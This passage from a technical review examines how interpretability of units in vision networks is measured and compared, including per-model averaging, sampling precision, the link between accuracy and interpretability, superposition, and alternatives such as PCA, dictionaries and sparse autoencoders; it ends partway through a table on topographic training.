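To compare whole networks, researchers need one score for each. Zimmermann and colleagues define per-model interpretability as the average of the per-unit scores over a representative subset of a model's units. This definition doesn't specify which layers to include or how much weight to give each, and these choices can affect a model's score by more than the difference between two models.

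### Which units count, and how much

Suppose a network has an early layer of 64 units with an average score of 0.90 and a late layer of 960 units with an average of 0.75. If every unit counts equally, the network scores

$$\frac{64 \times 0.90 + 960 \times 0.75}{1024} = 0.759.$$

If every layer counts equally, the model scores (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.825. The gap of 0.066 is more than half the difference between the best and the worst of the 835 models that Zimmermann and colleagues later scored.

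Both averages are valid. The unit average is the expected score of a unit picked at random from the whole network. The layer average gives a narrow early layer the same weight as a wide late one, so it suits someone who wants to follow the computation from stage to stage.

In their nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled a random layer and then a random unit within it, which estimates an average where every layer counts equally. For the 835 models, they scored every unit and averaged over all units, so layers with more units have more influence on the result. The two sets of model scores therefore measure different quantities. They also differ in how units were scored, since the first study used people and the second used an image-similarity model.

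| Study | Layers | Units | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine models | Convolutional and normalization layers and block outputs; feedforward layers in transformers | Random layer, then random unit; 84 per model | Mean |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 835 models | All but the first and last | All except constant ones | Mean, with the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Colin and colleagues, six models | Last representation only | SAE directions that matter most for 559 photographs | Median |

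The nine-model study made an exception for GoogLeNet and, following earlier work, used only the last layers of its inception blocks, the modules that make up the network. GoogLeNet's score therefore leaves out kinds of layer that count towards ResNet-50's, which gives GoogLeNet a slight advantage if those layers are harder to understand.

A model's median score is less sensitive than its mean to a minority of very bad features. If people can make no sense of 30% of the features, the mean drops considerably, but the median still falls among the features they understand. Colin and colleagues used the median in their comparison because the scores were far from normally distributed.

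### How precise the scores are

With 30 answers, a single unit's score has a standard error of about 0.07 if its true score is 0.8. The average over a model's units is more precise, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of units.

Suppose a researcher tests *n* random units with *m* answers each. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of the units' true scores, and *v* the average of $p(1-p)$ over those true scores *p*. If all answers are independent, the standard error of the model's mean is

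$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{v}{nm}}.$$

The total number of answers, *nm*, determines the cost. A fixed budget therefore fixes the second term, and only testing more units reduces the first. The table assumes 2,520 answers, the number per model and type of explanation in the nine-model study. It also assumes that true scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.10, which gives *v* = 0.15.

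| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error for a unit with a true score of 0.8 | Standard error of the model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 90 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 84 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| 840 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.008 |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

Repeating trials tells us more about the sampled units, but it doesn't help if those units are unusual. For a fixed total number of answers, the model's mean score is most precise with one answer per unit, although the scores of single units are then useless. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted both a precise mean and usable unit scores. They chose 30 answers per unit because they were willing to accept a standard deviation of 0.1 for each unit.

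Colin and colleagues chose to test hundreds of features per model, with only a few clicks on each. They based this on a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, checking how closely smaller designs reproduced the average from the full data. Using 30 of the neurons gave a standard deviation of 0.014, while using all 80 with three trials on a single image gave 0.028. They take this as support for testing many features, but the design with more neurons did worse, perhaps because it used fewer answers.

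The pilot also understates the error from testing few units, because it measured that error against the average of the same 80 neurons it sampled from. With 60 neurons the standard deviation was 0.006, largely because 60 is most of 80. With 60 neurons from a large population, the same spread would give a standard deviation of about 0.013. Colin and colleagues make the better argument that the 80 neurons are also a sample, so only testing more units can bring the estimate closer to the average of the whole model.

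A model's mean score can be precise even when its units differ widely. The error bars in the nine-model study are 95% confidence intervals for the mean. If unit scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the interval is about ±3.2 percentage points with 84 units and ±0.3 with 8,400, though the units differ just as much in both cases. Two models can also have the same mean but very different units. If every unit in one model scores 0.80, while in another 60% of units score 1.0 and 40% score 0.5, both means are 0.80, but in the second model people understand most units perfectly and can only guess about the rest.

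For the 835 models, Zimmermann and colleagues instead show the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of unit scores, which describes their spread. Sampling error hardly matters because they scored every unit. The remaining uncertainty comes from errors in the MIS itself, which testing more units can't remove.

### Nine models tested with people

Zimmermann and colleagues had reasons to expect larger models to be easier to understand. A model with more units might need less superposition. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which could mean they rely on features people recognise.

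The nine models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with 89 million. The others were DenseNet-201, a standard and a wider ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, and an adversarially robust ResNet-50, trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to its input.

All nine models scored about 80% with photographs, and few of the differences between them were statistically significant. No model was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse. Scores did not improve with larger models, more training data or adversarial robustness, and they were unrelated to how closely a model's decisions resembled people's.

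Robustness did help with feature visualizations. Participants did substantially better with those of the robust ResNet-50 than with those of the standard one.

The study could have missed small differences. Zimmermann and colleagues designed it to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which they consider large enough to matter in practice. In a pilot, the standard deviation of unit scores was 0.15, and they calculated that they needed at least 86 units per model. They used 84 because this gave a whole number of participants. With that standard deviation, the 95% margin for the difference between two models is about 4.5 points. Large gains are therefore unlikely, but a gain of 2 or 3 points can't be ruled out.

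The models compared also differed in more than scale. ConvNeXt-B differs from GoogLeNet in architecture as well as size, and CLIP ResNet-50 has a different training task as well as more data. The largest vision transformer at the time had 22 billion parameters, but its weights weren't public, so the study couldn't test it. The study gives good evidence that people didn't find newer models of moderate size much easier to understand, but it didn't isolate the effect of scale.

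An average that weights every layer equally can also hide changes in opposite directions, because they can cancel out. In both CLIP models, later layers scored clearly higher than earlier ones, but the difference was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so.

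Counting every unit equally would give more weight to the later layers of a ResNet, which are wider. This may be why CLIP ResNet-50 ranks above the ordinary ResNet-50 in the 835-model comparison. The feedforward layers of a ViT all have the same width, so the CLIP ViT would gain nothing from the change in weighting, and it ranks last of the nine.

### The survey of 835 models

The MIS made it possible to score every unit instead of a sample. Zimmermann and colleagues took nearly all of their 835 models from timm, a public library of vision models. The models differ in architecture and training data, but all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the models' more than 70 million units with people would have cost over $1 billion. At the per-unit cost implied by their earlier estimate of $25,000 for GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units,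 the total would be about $250 million, which is still far too expensive.

The model averages range from about 0.80 to 0.908, with GoogLeNet the highest. Most models lie close together in the middle of the ranking, with larger differences at both ends.

The best units score about the same in every model, with a 95th percentile of about 0.95. Models differ mostly in their worst units. In models with little or moderate variation, the scores form a single hump with a longer tail towards low scores. The most variable models have a second hump slightly above 0.5, so people could probably do little better than guess on those units. A model whose good units average 0.91 and whose bad units average 0.55 would average 0.80 overall if 31% of its units were bad.

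This makes the mean a poor description of the weakest models, because few of their units score near it. The share of units close to chance is probably more useful to someone studying a particular circuit.

Colin and colleagues link the tail to superposition, but how units are counted may explain part of it. The four most variable models are three versions of ResMLP and one GMixer. These architectures alternate between layers that combine numbers within a patch and layers that combine patches. In a layer that combines patches, each output corresponds to a position in the image instead of a feature, so there may be little to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues show one low-scoring unit from each of these four models. Judging by the layer names, three of those units come from layers that combine patches.

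### Layer type, depth and width

Linear layers scored highest on average, followed by convolutional layers, batch normalization and layer normalization. The differences are small but statistically significant.

The gap between convolution and batch normalization is puzzling because batch normalization directly after a convolutional layer does not change the MIS. In a trained network, it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so the channel's spatial mean changes in the same way. This either preserves the channel's ranking of images or, if the multiplier is negative, reverses it. Reversing it has no effect on the MIS, which treats positive and negative images symmetrically. The gap must therefore come from other arrangements, such as normalization before the convolution, or from models that have only one of the two layer types.

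Zimmermann and colleagues also found that scores start high, fall over the first fifth of a network, then rise steadily and drop again in the last tenth. Wider layers tend to score higher than narrower ones in the same network. This fits the superposition hypothesis, since a wider layer can give more features their own unit.

Both trends look stronger in the main plots than they are for individual layers. To make the plots readable, Zimmermann and colleagues sorted the layers into 30 groups by depth or five by width, and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the variation within each group. They give the correlations for ungrouped layers in an appendix.

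| Property | Type of layer | Correlation of group averages | Correlation of ungrouped layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Depth | Batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Depth | Layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Width | Convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width | Batch normalization | 0.41 | Near 0 |

A correlation of 0.26 means width accounts for about 7% of the variation between layers. Zimmermann and colleagues see a hint that widening layers, rather than adding more of them, could make a model more interpretable. The evidence is weak. They compared layers within a network, where wider layers are often also later, and they acknowledge that depth may explain part of the trend. A better test would train the same architecture at several widths.

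### Training time

In the ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues tracked through training, the average MIS peaked after the first of 100 passes over ImageNet, then declined slowly while accuracy kept rising. The initial gain came mostly from later layers, and early layers didn't improve.

In the workshop version, Zimmermann and colleagues found most of the gain in the last batch normalization layer of each block. The final version shows no general difference between convolution and batch normalization layers, as expected if normalization doesn't change the ranking of images.

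They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, because a blue image is more likely to show a fish. Later it replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder to understand. The units whose scores fell most fit this explanation. After the first pass, their top images share an obvious visual property, but after the last pass, what they share is less clear.

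This was a single training run, so other networks may behave differently. But if the pattern is general, one model may score higher than another simply because its training was shorter, and a very high average can indicate that a network has learned only simple features.

### Whether accurate models are harder to understand

Across the 835 models, the average MIS falls as ImageNet accuracy rises. The text of the final version gives a correlation of −0.5 and a rank correlation of −0.55, while the plot gives −0.54 and −0.59. The workshop version has the same discrepancy. Accuracy accounts for only 25% to 29% of the variation in scores.

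A model can therefore be accurate without losing much interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues list the models that no other model beats on both measures, including these five:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

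EVA-02 small, a vision transformer, is more than 16 points more accurate than GoogLeNet, yet its average MIS is only 0.018 lower.

The correlation also doesn't show that accuracy itself makes units harder to understand. Many of the 835 models are variants of the same architecture with different training, so they aren't independent evidence. Many of the most accurate models are vision transformers, which use layer normalization, and layer normalization units score lowest. Part of the correlation may reflect which layers the models contain. The ResNet-50 training run is better evidence on this point because accuracy rose and the score fell while the architecture stayed the same.

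Studies with people have not confirmed the correlation. Across the nine models, whose accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, scores with photographs showed no relation to accuracy, while scores with feature visualizations declined as accuracy rose. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation across six models. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for localizability, −0.60 for plausibility and −0.48 for agreement. The correlations with segmentation performance ranged from −0.54 to −0.77, and those with performance on a task about which patches belong to the same object were close to zero.

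Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent. The data are too few to support this. Their correlations with accuracy are about as strong as the one across 835 models, and they fail to reach significance only because six models leave so much room for chance. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models has the limits

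$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

For *r* = −0.48 and *n* = 6, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.93 to 0.54, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. If the true correlation is −0.5, a study of six models has about a one-in-six chance of a significant result, and a study of nine has about a one-in-four chance. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 29 models. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the limited statistical power in their appendix.

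The studies also scored different things. Colin and colleagues tested the important directions in a model's last representation. Higher accuracy may be associated with less understandable units across the whole network but not in that representation.

### Locality across models and across units

The strongest predictor that Colin and colleagues found was locality, or how much of a feature's activation falls on a small part of the image. They measured it on the heatmaps with the Hoyer index. For a heatmap *x* with *n* pixels, it is

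$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

where $\lVert x \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x \rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. In a heatmap of 100 pixels where all active pixels have the same value, *H* is 0 if all 100 are active, 0.56 if 25 are, 0.89 if four are and 1 if only one is. The index ignores whether the active pixels lie next to each other, so four scattered pixels score as high as four adjacent ones.

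Averaged over each model's features, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). These correlations make sense, because an observer can see where to look when the hot region is small, but may not be able to tell what the parts of a diffuse region have in common. They also fit the finding that people located DINOv3's features better than DINOv2's, since DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features.

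However, six models are too few to rule out a coincidence or a common cause. Colin and colleagues compared the scores with about a dozen properties, so a few strong correlations could arise by chance. They call the figures rank correlations, but across six models without ties, rank correlations can only take certain values, such as 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. At least some of the figures are probably ordinary correlations, which one or two extreme models can largely determine.

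Plausibility also correlates strongly with the quality of the SAEs, which shows how easily such correlations can arise. Colin and colleagues report how much of the variation in each model's activations the SAE reproduces, from 71% for the two models trained on labelled images to 90% for SigLIP. The rank correlation between this share and plausibility, calculated from their published values, is −0.94, so people tended to give less fitting descriptions of features from models whose SAEs worked better. Colin and colleagues rightly point out that poor reconstruction can't explain the foundation models' low scores. But they can't tell whether locality itself matters or accompanies some other difference between the models, such as how easily an SAE can reproduce their activations.

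Similar doubts apply to the other predictor, agreement with people's judgments of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlations with the three scores were 0.84 or 0.85 on one dataset, but 0.6 to 0.71 on another, where they were not significant. Agreement about fine differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict the scores.

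The nine-model study seems to contradict the result for locality, since contrast within a unit's activation map hardly predicted its score.

Both results can be true because one compares models and the other compares units within a model. Suppose one model's features average 0.3 in locality and 0.70 in score, while another's average 0.6 and 0.85. Average locality and average score rise together across the two models, even if the more local features within each model are no easier to understand than the rest. This could happen if a training method makes features both more local and more meaningful. Using the model averages to predict single units would then be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of applying a relationship between groups to their members.

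The tasks also differ. A participant choosing between two images only needs to notice that one of them contains the pattern, but clicking on the pattern requires knowing where it is, so a concentrated response should help more with clicking. Colin and colleagues also tested SAE directions in transformers, while the contrast measure concerned channels of convolutional networks. They have locality and click scores for hundreds of features per model, so they could settle part of the question by correlating the two within each model.

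### How selecting units raises the average

A model's average score is only as representative as the units included in it. The 42 highest-scoring units in GoogLeNet, for example, had an average MIS of 0.99, and nearly any trained network probably has enough good units to look similarly interpretable if only those are counted.

Selecting which features to score can be reasonable if the selection serves the question. Colin and colleagues chose the features that contributed most to each model's classifications, so their scores measure how well people understand those features. People may understand the rest better or worse.

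Selection by how consistent a unit's images look is more of a problem. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, trained a small three-layer network on CLIP's image representations. In forward-forward training, each layer learns from its own objective and receives no error signal from later layers. They scored the resulting neurons in four steps:

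1. Find the 20 images that activate each neuron most, and measure how similar CLIP considers them.
2. Keep the 20 neurons in each layer with the most similar images.
3. Have a language model write captions for these images and summarise what they share in one sentence.
4. Have two language models judge, for each image, whether the sentence applies.

One judge found that the sentence applied to 83% of the images, and the other found that it applied to 82%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the learned neurons are highly explainable. But they had already discarded the neurons whose top images looked least alike, and they give no score for an unselected sample. They report results for 430 neurons without explaining why the total isn't a multiple of 20.

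The effect of such a selection can be large. Let μ be the average score of all neurons in a layer, σ the standard deviation of their scores, and *r* the correlation between the score and the measure used to select neurons. If both are roughly normally distributed, the selected neurons have an average score of

$$\mu + i\,r\,\sigma,$$

where *i* depends on how strict the selection is. It is 2.42 for the top 2%, such as 20 neurons out of 1,000. With μ = 0.60, σ = 0.15 and *r* = 0.6, the selected neurons average 0.60 + 2.42 × 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.82. A result like the one Tang and colleagues report could therefore come from a layer whose typical neuron scores only 0.60. The size of their layers isn't stated, but on ImageNet each has at least one neuron for each of about 300 categories, so they kept at most 7% of them.

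Using the same images for selection and scoring can raise the average further. A neuron's top 20 images may look alike partly by chance, which makes the neuron more likely both to be selected and to score well. Selecting neurons on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage, but the result would still describe only the best neurons. Tang and colleagues could estimate the layer's average by scoring a random sample of its neurons in the same way, which would take little effort because language models do all the judging.

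## Whether single units are the right thing to score

A unit's score describes that unit, whatever else is true of the network. But researchers usually want unit scores because they hope to understand the network, and this hope depends on three premises:

1. **Features are directions.** The strength of a feature in an image is a weighted sum of the activations in a layer.
2. **The directions coincide with units.** Each feature has a unit of its own, so the weighted sum has only one term.
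3. **Understanding the units helps to understand the network.** Someone who knows what each unit responds to knows much of what the network computes.

Per-unit scoring and methods that search for better directions, such as sparse autoencoders, both assume that features are directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Only per-unit scoring also requires those directions to coincide with units, and most of the dispute is about this second assumption.

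### Why features might line up with units

Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which favors keeping features in separate units. Suppose a network needs to ignore weak signs of fur. If a unit carries only fur, it can subtract 1 and replace negative results with zero, so a fur signal of 0.6 becomes 0 and a signal of 3 becomes 2. If the unit instead carries the sum of fur and wheels, a fur signal of 0.6 still gives 0 when there are no wheels, but gives 0.4 when the wheel signal is 0.8, so the unit can't apply a threshold to fur alone.

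Klindt and colleagues say that researchers have passed this explanation on informally, and they offer a more formal argument for it. The explanation doesn't apply without a nonlinear function, because the next layer's weights can then undo any mixing of the units.

Ghiasi and colleagues' results on vision transformers fit this explanation. The feedforward neurons, which gave recognisable images, each pass through a nonlinear function individually, while the entries of the keys, queries and values don't. However, the feedforward layer is also wider, so their comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of the nonlinear function.

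### Three features in two units

Superposition is the main reason to doubt that features align with single units, since a layer that represents more features than it has units can't give each feature its own unit. Suppose a layer has two units and represents cats, bridges and mushrooms. The table shows the activations before any nonlinear function, and three directions that combine the units.

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat direction: (unit 1 + unit 2) / 2 | Bridge direction: (unit 2 − unit 1) / 2 | Mushroom direction: (unit 1 − unit 2) / 2 |
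|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Cat on a bridge | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Mushroom by a bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds equally to cats and mushrooms, and unit 2 responds equally to cats and bridges, but the activation along each of the three directions is positive for only one feature. A bridge and a mushroom in the same image cancel out, though few photographs show both.

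A later layer can recover all three features even if this layer replaces negative values with zero. A cat then gives (1, 1), a bridge (0, 1) and a mushroom (1, 0). Unit 2 minus unit 1 is still positive only for bridges, unit 1 minus unit 2 only for mushrooms, and the sum of both units minus 1 only for cats.

Someone who scored the two units on a naming task would conclude that the layer is hard to understand, even though it represents three simple features. A per-unit score therefore depends both on how understandable the features are and on how the network spreads them across its units.

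### What happens when the axes rotate

If features pointed in arbitrary directions, a random direction would match a labelled concept as often as a unit does. Bau and colleagues treated this as the default assumption, because an earlier study had found no difference between single high-level units and random combinations of them. They tested it on the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places.

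They multiplied the layer's activations *f*(*x*) by a random rotation matrix *Q*, which makes each of the 256 new units a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rest of the network, *g*, can undo the rotation before it continues:

$$g\bigl(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\bigr) = g\bigl(f(x)\bigr).$$

The rotated network therefore produces the same outputs as the original, so any change in the number of detectors comes only from the choice of axes.

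Network Dissection found detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts in the rotated layer. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased.

This is strong evidence that units are better than random directions, and that not just any set of axes would produce the detectors. But it doesn't show that units are the best directions. Suppose each feature were an equal mixture of three units. Each of those units would have a weight of 0.58 in the feature's direction. In 256 dimensions, the largest weight in a random direction of length 1 is typically only about 0.19. The units would therefore still match the features much better than random directions do, and a rotation would still destroy most of the detectors.

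The size of the drop may also depend on the threshold, since Network Dissection considers only the top 0.5% of activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* warns that comparing layers using only their highest activations can make a layer look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower ones. The threshold could hide some matches for the rotated axes, though probably not enough to explain a loss of 80%.

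### Directions from clusters of images

Klindt and colleagues looked for better directions in an early layer, with 256 neurons, of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means, an algorithm that sorts images into *K* groups according to their activations. It starts with *K* provisional centres, assigns each image to the most similar centre, moves each centre to the average of its images' activations, and repeats the last two steps until the centres barely move. Each final centre is a direction in activation space.

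The top images of the K-means directions had a higher interpretability index than those of the neurons. The K-means directions also scored higher than those from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder, and changing *K* between 128, 256 and 512 made little difference. When Klindt and colleagues split the neurons into a less interpretable and a more interpretable half, K-means found better directions within each half. In the simulated 2-AFC task, the directions were more predictable than the neurons at every level of difficulty. The advantage was largest when the simulation compared images by colour and smallest when it compared them by class label.

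They also tested whether two neurons can be more interpretable together than apart. For neurons *a* and *b*, they defined synergy as

$$\mathrm{II}(a+b) - \max\bigl[\mathrm{II}(a), \mathrm{II}(b)\bigr],$$

after putting both neurons' activations on the same scale. Most pairs had negative synergy, so adding two neurons usually made matters worse. A good number had positive synergy, as we would expect if some features were shared between neurons. The neurons that were already most interpretable had the least to gain.

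However, the comparison favours K-means. K-means groups images that produce similar responses across the whole layer, so the top images of a K-means direction tend to be alike in many ways, and the index gives high scores to this overall similarity. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between neurons and clusters in untrained networks, which have no learned features to recover, so part of the gap in the trained network must come from the method and the images. Since a similarity model did all the scoring, the result also doesn't establish that people understand the directions better.

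### Principal components and completeness

Another argument against single units is that they give an incomplete picture of a layer. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, borrowed from neuroscience the idea of a tuning dimension, a property of the image, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variation in a group of neurons. They expected seven such dimensions in the first two layers of GoogLeNet, including the frequency and angle of edges and several colour contrasts. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, found all seven in both layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) missed two in the first layer and one in the second. The researchers warn of confirmation bias, because they judged the matches themselves and already knew what they hoped to see.

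The later version of the study, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), makes the stronger claim in its title. It measures completeness by how much of the variance in a layer's activations a set of directions explains. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation perpendicular to all earlier ones.

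In the two-unit example, suppose each feature appears alone in a third of the images. Each unit then explains 50% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 75%. That component puts bridges at one end, mushrooms at the other and cats in the middle, and the second component separates cats from the rest. Someone with time to study only one direction would learn more from the first component than from either unit.

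Dey and colleagues found that relatively few components explain much of the variance in a layer's activations. They also report that components are significantly more interpretable than neurons. In most AlexNet layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. They recommend components only for networks like AlexNet.

PCA necessarily explains at least as much variance as the same number of neurons, because no other set of that many perpendicular directions explains more. The ablation result isn't guaranteed but is unsurprising, since removing the top components removes more of the signal than removing the same number of neurons. The claim about interpretability matters more here. Features in superposition outnumber the units and can't all be perpendicular. PCA can't give each of them its own direction, because it gives at most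 as many directions as there are units, all perpendicular.

### A comparison with people

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested people on neurons and on directions from a learned dictionary. The study used 80 neurons from 43 layers of a ResNet-50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG-16. The final version of the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

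The directions came from non-negative matrix factorization. Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per neuron. The method approximates it as

$$A \approx Z D^{\top},$$

where each column of *D* is a direction and each row of *Z* gives the strength of every direction in one image. No entry of either table can be negative, so the method can only add directions together and never subtract them. This suits layers whose activations are never negative. Colin and colleagues preferred it to sparse autoencoders, which can learn directions that such activations never take and are sensitive to training settings.

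They matched each neuron with one direction:

1. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most.
2. They used the activations of the neuron's whole layer on these images to learn a dictionary of ten directions.
3. They chose the direction that was the strongest of the ten in the largest number of images.

They then ran the 2-AFC task with ten trials for each neuron and each direction. Each participant saw only neurons or only directions. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the study successfully.

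Participants in the first experiment could often answer by elimination, so in the other two, Colin and colleagues chose negative references from the same classes as the positive ones, or from related classes if necessary. They acknowledge that this only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Participants | Neurons | Dictionary directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary negative references | 133 | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 points |
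| ResNet-50, matched negative references | 130 | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 points |
| VGG-16, matched negative references | 129 | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 points |

People did better with the directions than with neurons in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant. The gap in ResNet-50 nearly doubled once elimination became harder, which suggests that elimination had helped people more with neurons than with directions.

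Colin and colleagues also estimated how sensitive each network's output was to each neuron and each direction. They found no significant difference between the two in ResNet-50, while VGG-16's output was slightly more sensitive to the directions. The extra clarity therefore didn't come from choosing directions that hardly affect the output.

They also conclude that the advantage of directions grows with depth. Accuracy rose with depth for the directions, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet-50 and 0.38 in VGG-16. For neurons the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. But a significant correlation and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. With 80 units, the gap between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG-16 could easily be due to chance. The evidence for ResNet-50 is somewhat better because the gap is larger.

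This comparison is the best evidence that directions can be easier to understand than units, because it uses human judgments and pairs each unit with a direction. But the pairing favors the directions, since each one is the most common of ten patterns in the unit's top images. If a unit responds to cats in 200 of those images and to cars in 100, the chosen direction may capture only the cats. People will find that direction easier to understand, but it explains only part of what the unit does. A full account would need at least one more direction for the cars.

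The experiment therefore shows that a clearer direction exists near a typical neuron. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries learned from full layer activations to future research, so it remains untested whether such a dictionary would be easier to understand than all of the layer's units.

### What a dictionary can get wrong

A dictionary is itself a trained model, and it can reproduce a layer's activations well without containing understandable directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested this in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They trained three kinds of SAE on image patches from three vision transformers (DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP), using three collections of photographs, for a total of 27 combinations.

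They adapted the autointerpretability score, which researchers had developed for language models, in four steps:

1. Divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and have a vision-language model describe each square.
2. Give a language model the descriptions and activations for five images that strongly activate an SAE entry, and ask what the entry responds to.
3. Have the language model use this explanation to predict the activations in ten other images from their descriptions alone. Five of the images strongly activate the entry and five are random.
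4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

For each kind of SAE, the table gives the range of variance reproduced and the averages of the other published figures over the nine combinations. "Vanilla" SAEs use a penalty to encourage sparsity, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, and matching-pursuit SAEs choose entries one at a time.

| Kind of SAE | Share of entries active | Variance reproduced | MonoSemanticity | Autointerpretability |
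|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93–99% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reproduced the activations well, but their interpretability scores were low. MonoSemanticity ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106 across the 27 combinations, whereas Pach and colleagues had reported roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs of similar relative size trained on whole images. No combination had an autointerpretability score above 0.44.

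The two interpretability scores also give different rankings. Matching-pursuit SAEs are the best of the three by autointerpretability and the worst by MonoSemanticity. Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two scores, or between either score and the usual measures of SAE quality.

The MonoSemanticity scores may be low partly because of the use of patches. The score compares whole images, and an entry that responds to a bird's leg can be active in images that differ in almost everything else. Filus and Pokuciński showed that scores from different image encoders aren't comparable. The vanilla SAEs are also poor examples of the method, because half the entries in their codes are active and a sparse code should have few.

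The autointerpretability score depends on the descriptions of the squares, the explanation and the prediction, as well as on the SAE entry. Chiaburu and colleagues accept that a low score may therefore not be due to the entry. They compared the score with people's answers on 14 images for two entries and found a correlation of 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The study is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee understandable directions, but it compares SAEs only with one another, so it doesn't show that the directions are worse than the networks' own neurons.

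A dictionary also never reconstructs the activations completely, and a feature in the part it misses would get no score. But the layer's own units contain everything that the layer passes on.

Finally, some features may not be single directions. Chiaburu and colleagues cite research on concepts that occupy subspaces of several dimensions or lie on curved surfaces called manifolds. The angle of a curve is a plausible example, since GoogLeNet has many curve detectors that each respond to a different range of angles. A dictionary might give each range its own entry, but someone studying the entries separately could miss that they form a continuous scale.

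### Structure that a score for one unit misses

Even a perfect understanding of each unit wouldn't show which units work together. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, present a case where training seems to have changed how units act as a group while single units stayed equally selective. They trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. In each attention layer they placed the output units on an imaginary grid of 16 by 24 positions, and they added a penalty to the loss for differences between neighbours' weights:

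$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2.$$

The sum runs over all neighbouring pairs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages neighbours to behave similarly, somewhat as neighbouring cells in the visual cortex do.

To measure what groups of units do, they selected the 16 units that a class activated most. They copied these units' activations from an image of that class into the network's processing of an image from another class, and recorded how much the output changed. They then divided the change by the effect of copying 16 random units. For single units, they measured how unevenly each unit's activation was distributed over the classes:

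$$M_u = \frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}},$$

where *H* is the entropy of the distribution. $M_u$ is 1 if only one class activates the unit and 0 if all classes activate it equally.

| Strength of the penalty (α) | Effect of the 16 units relative to random units | Average $M_u$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.234 | 61.2% |
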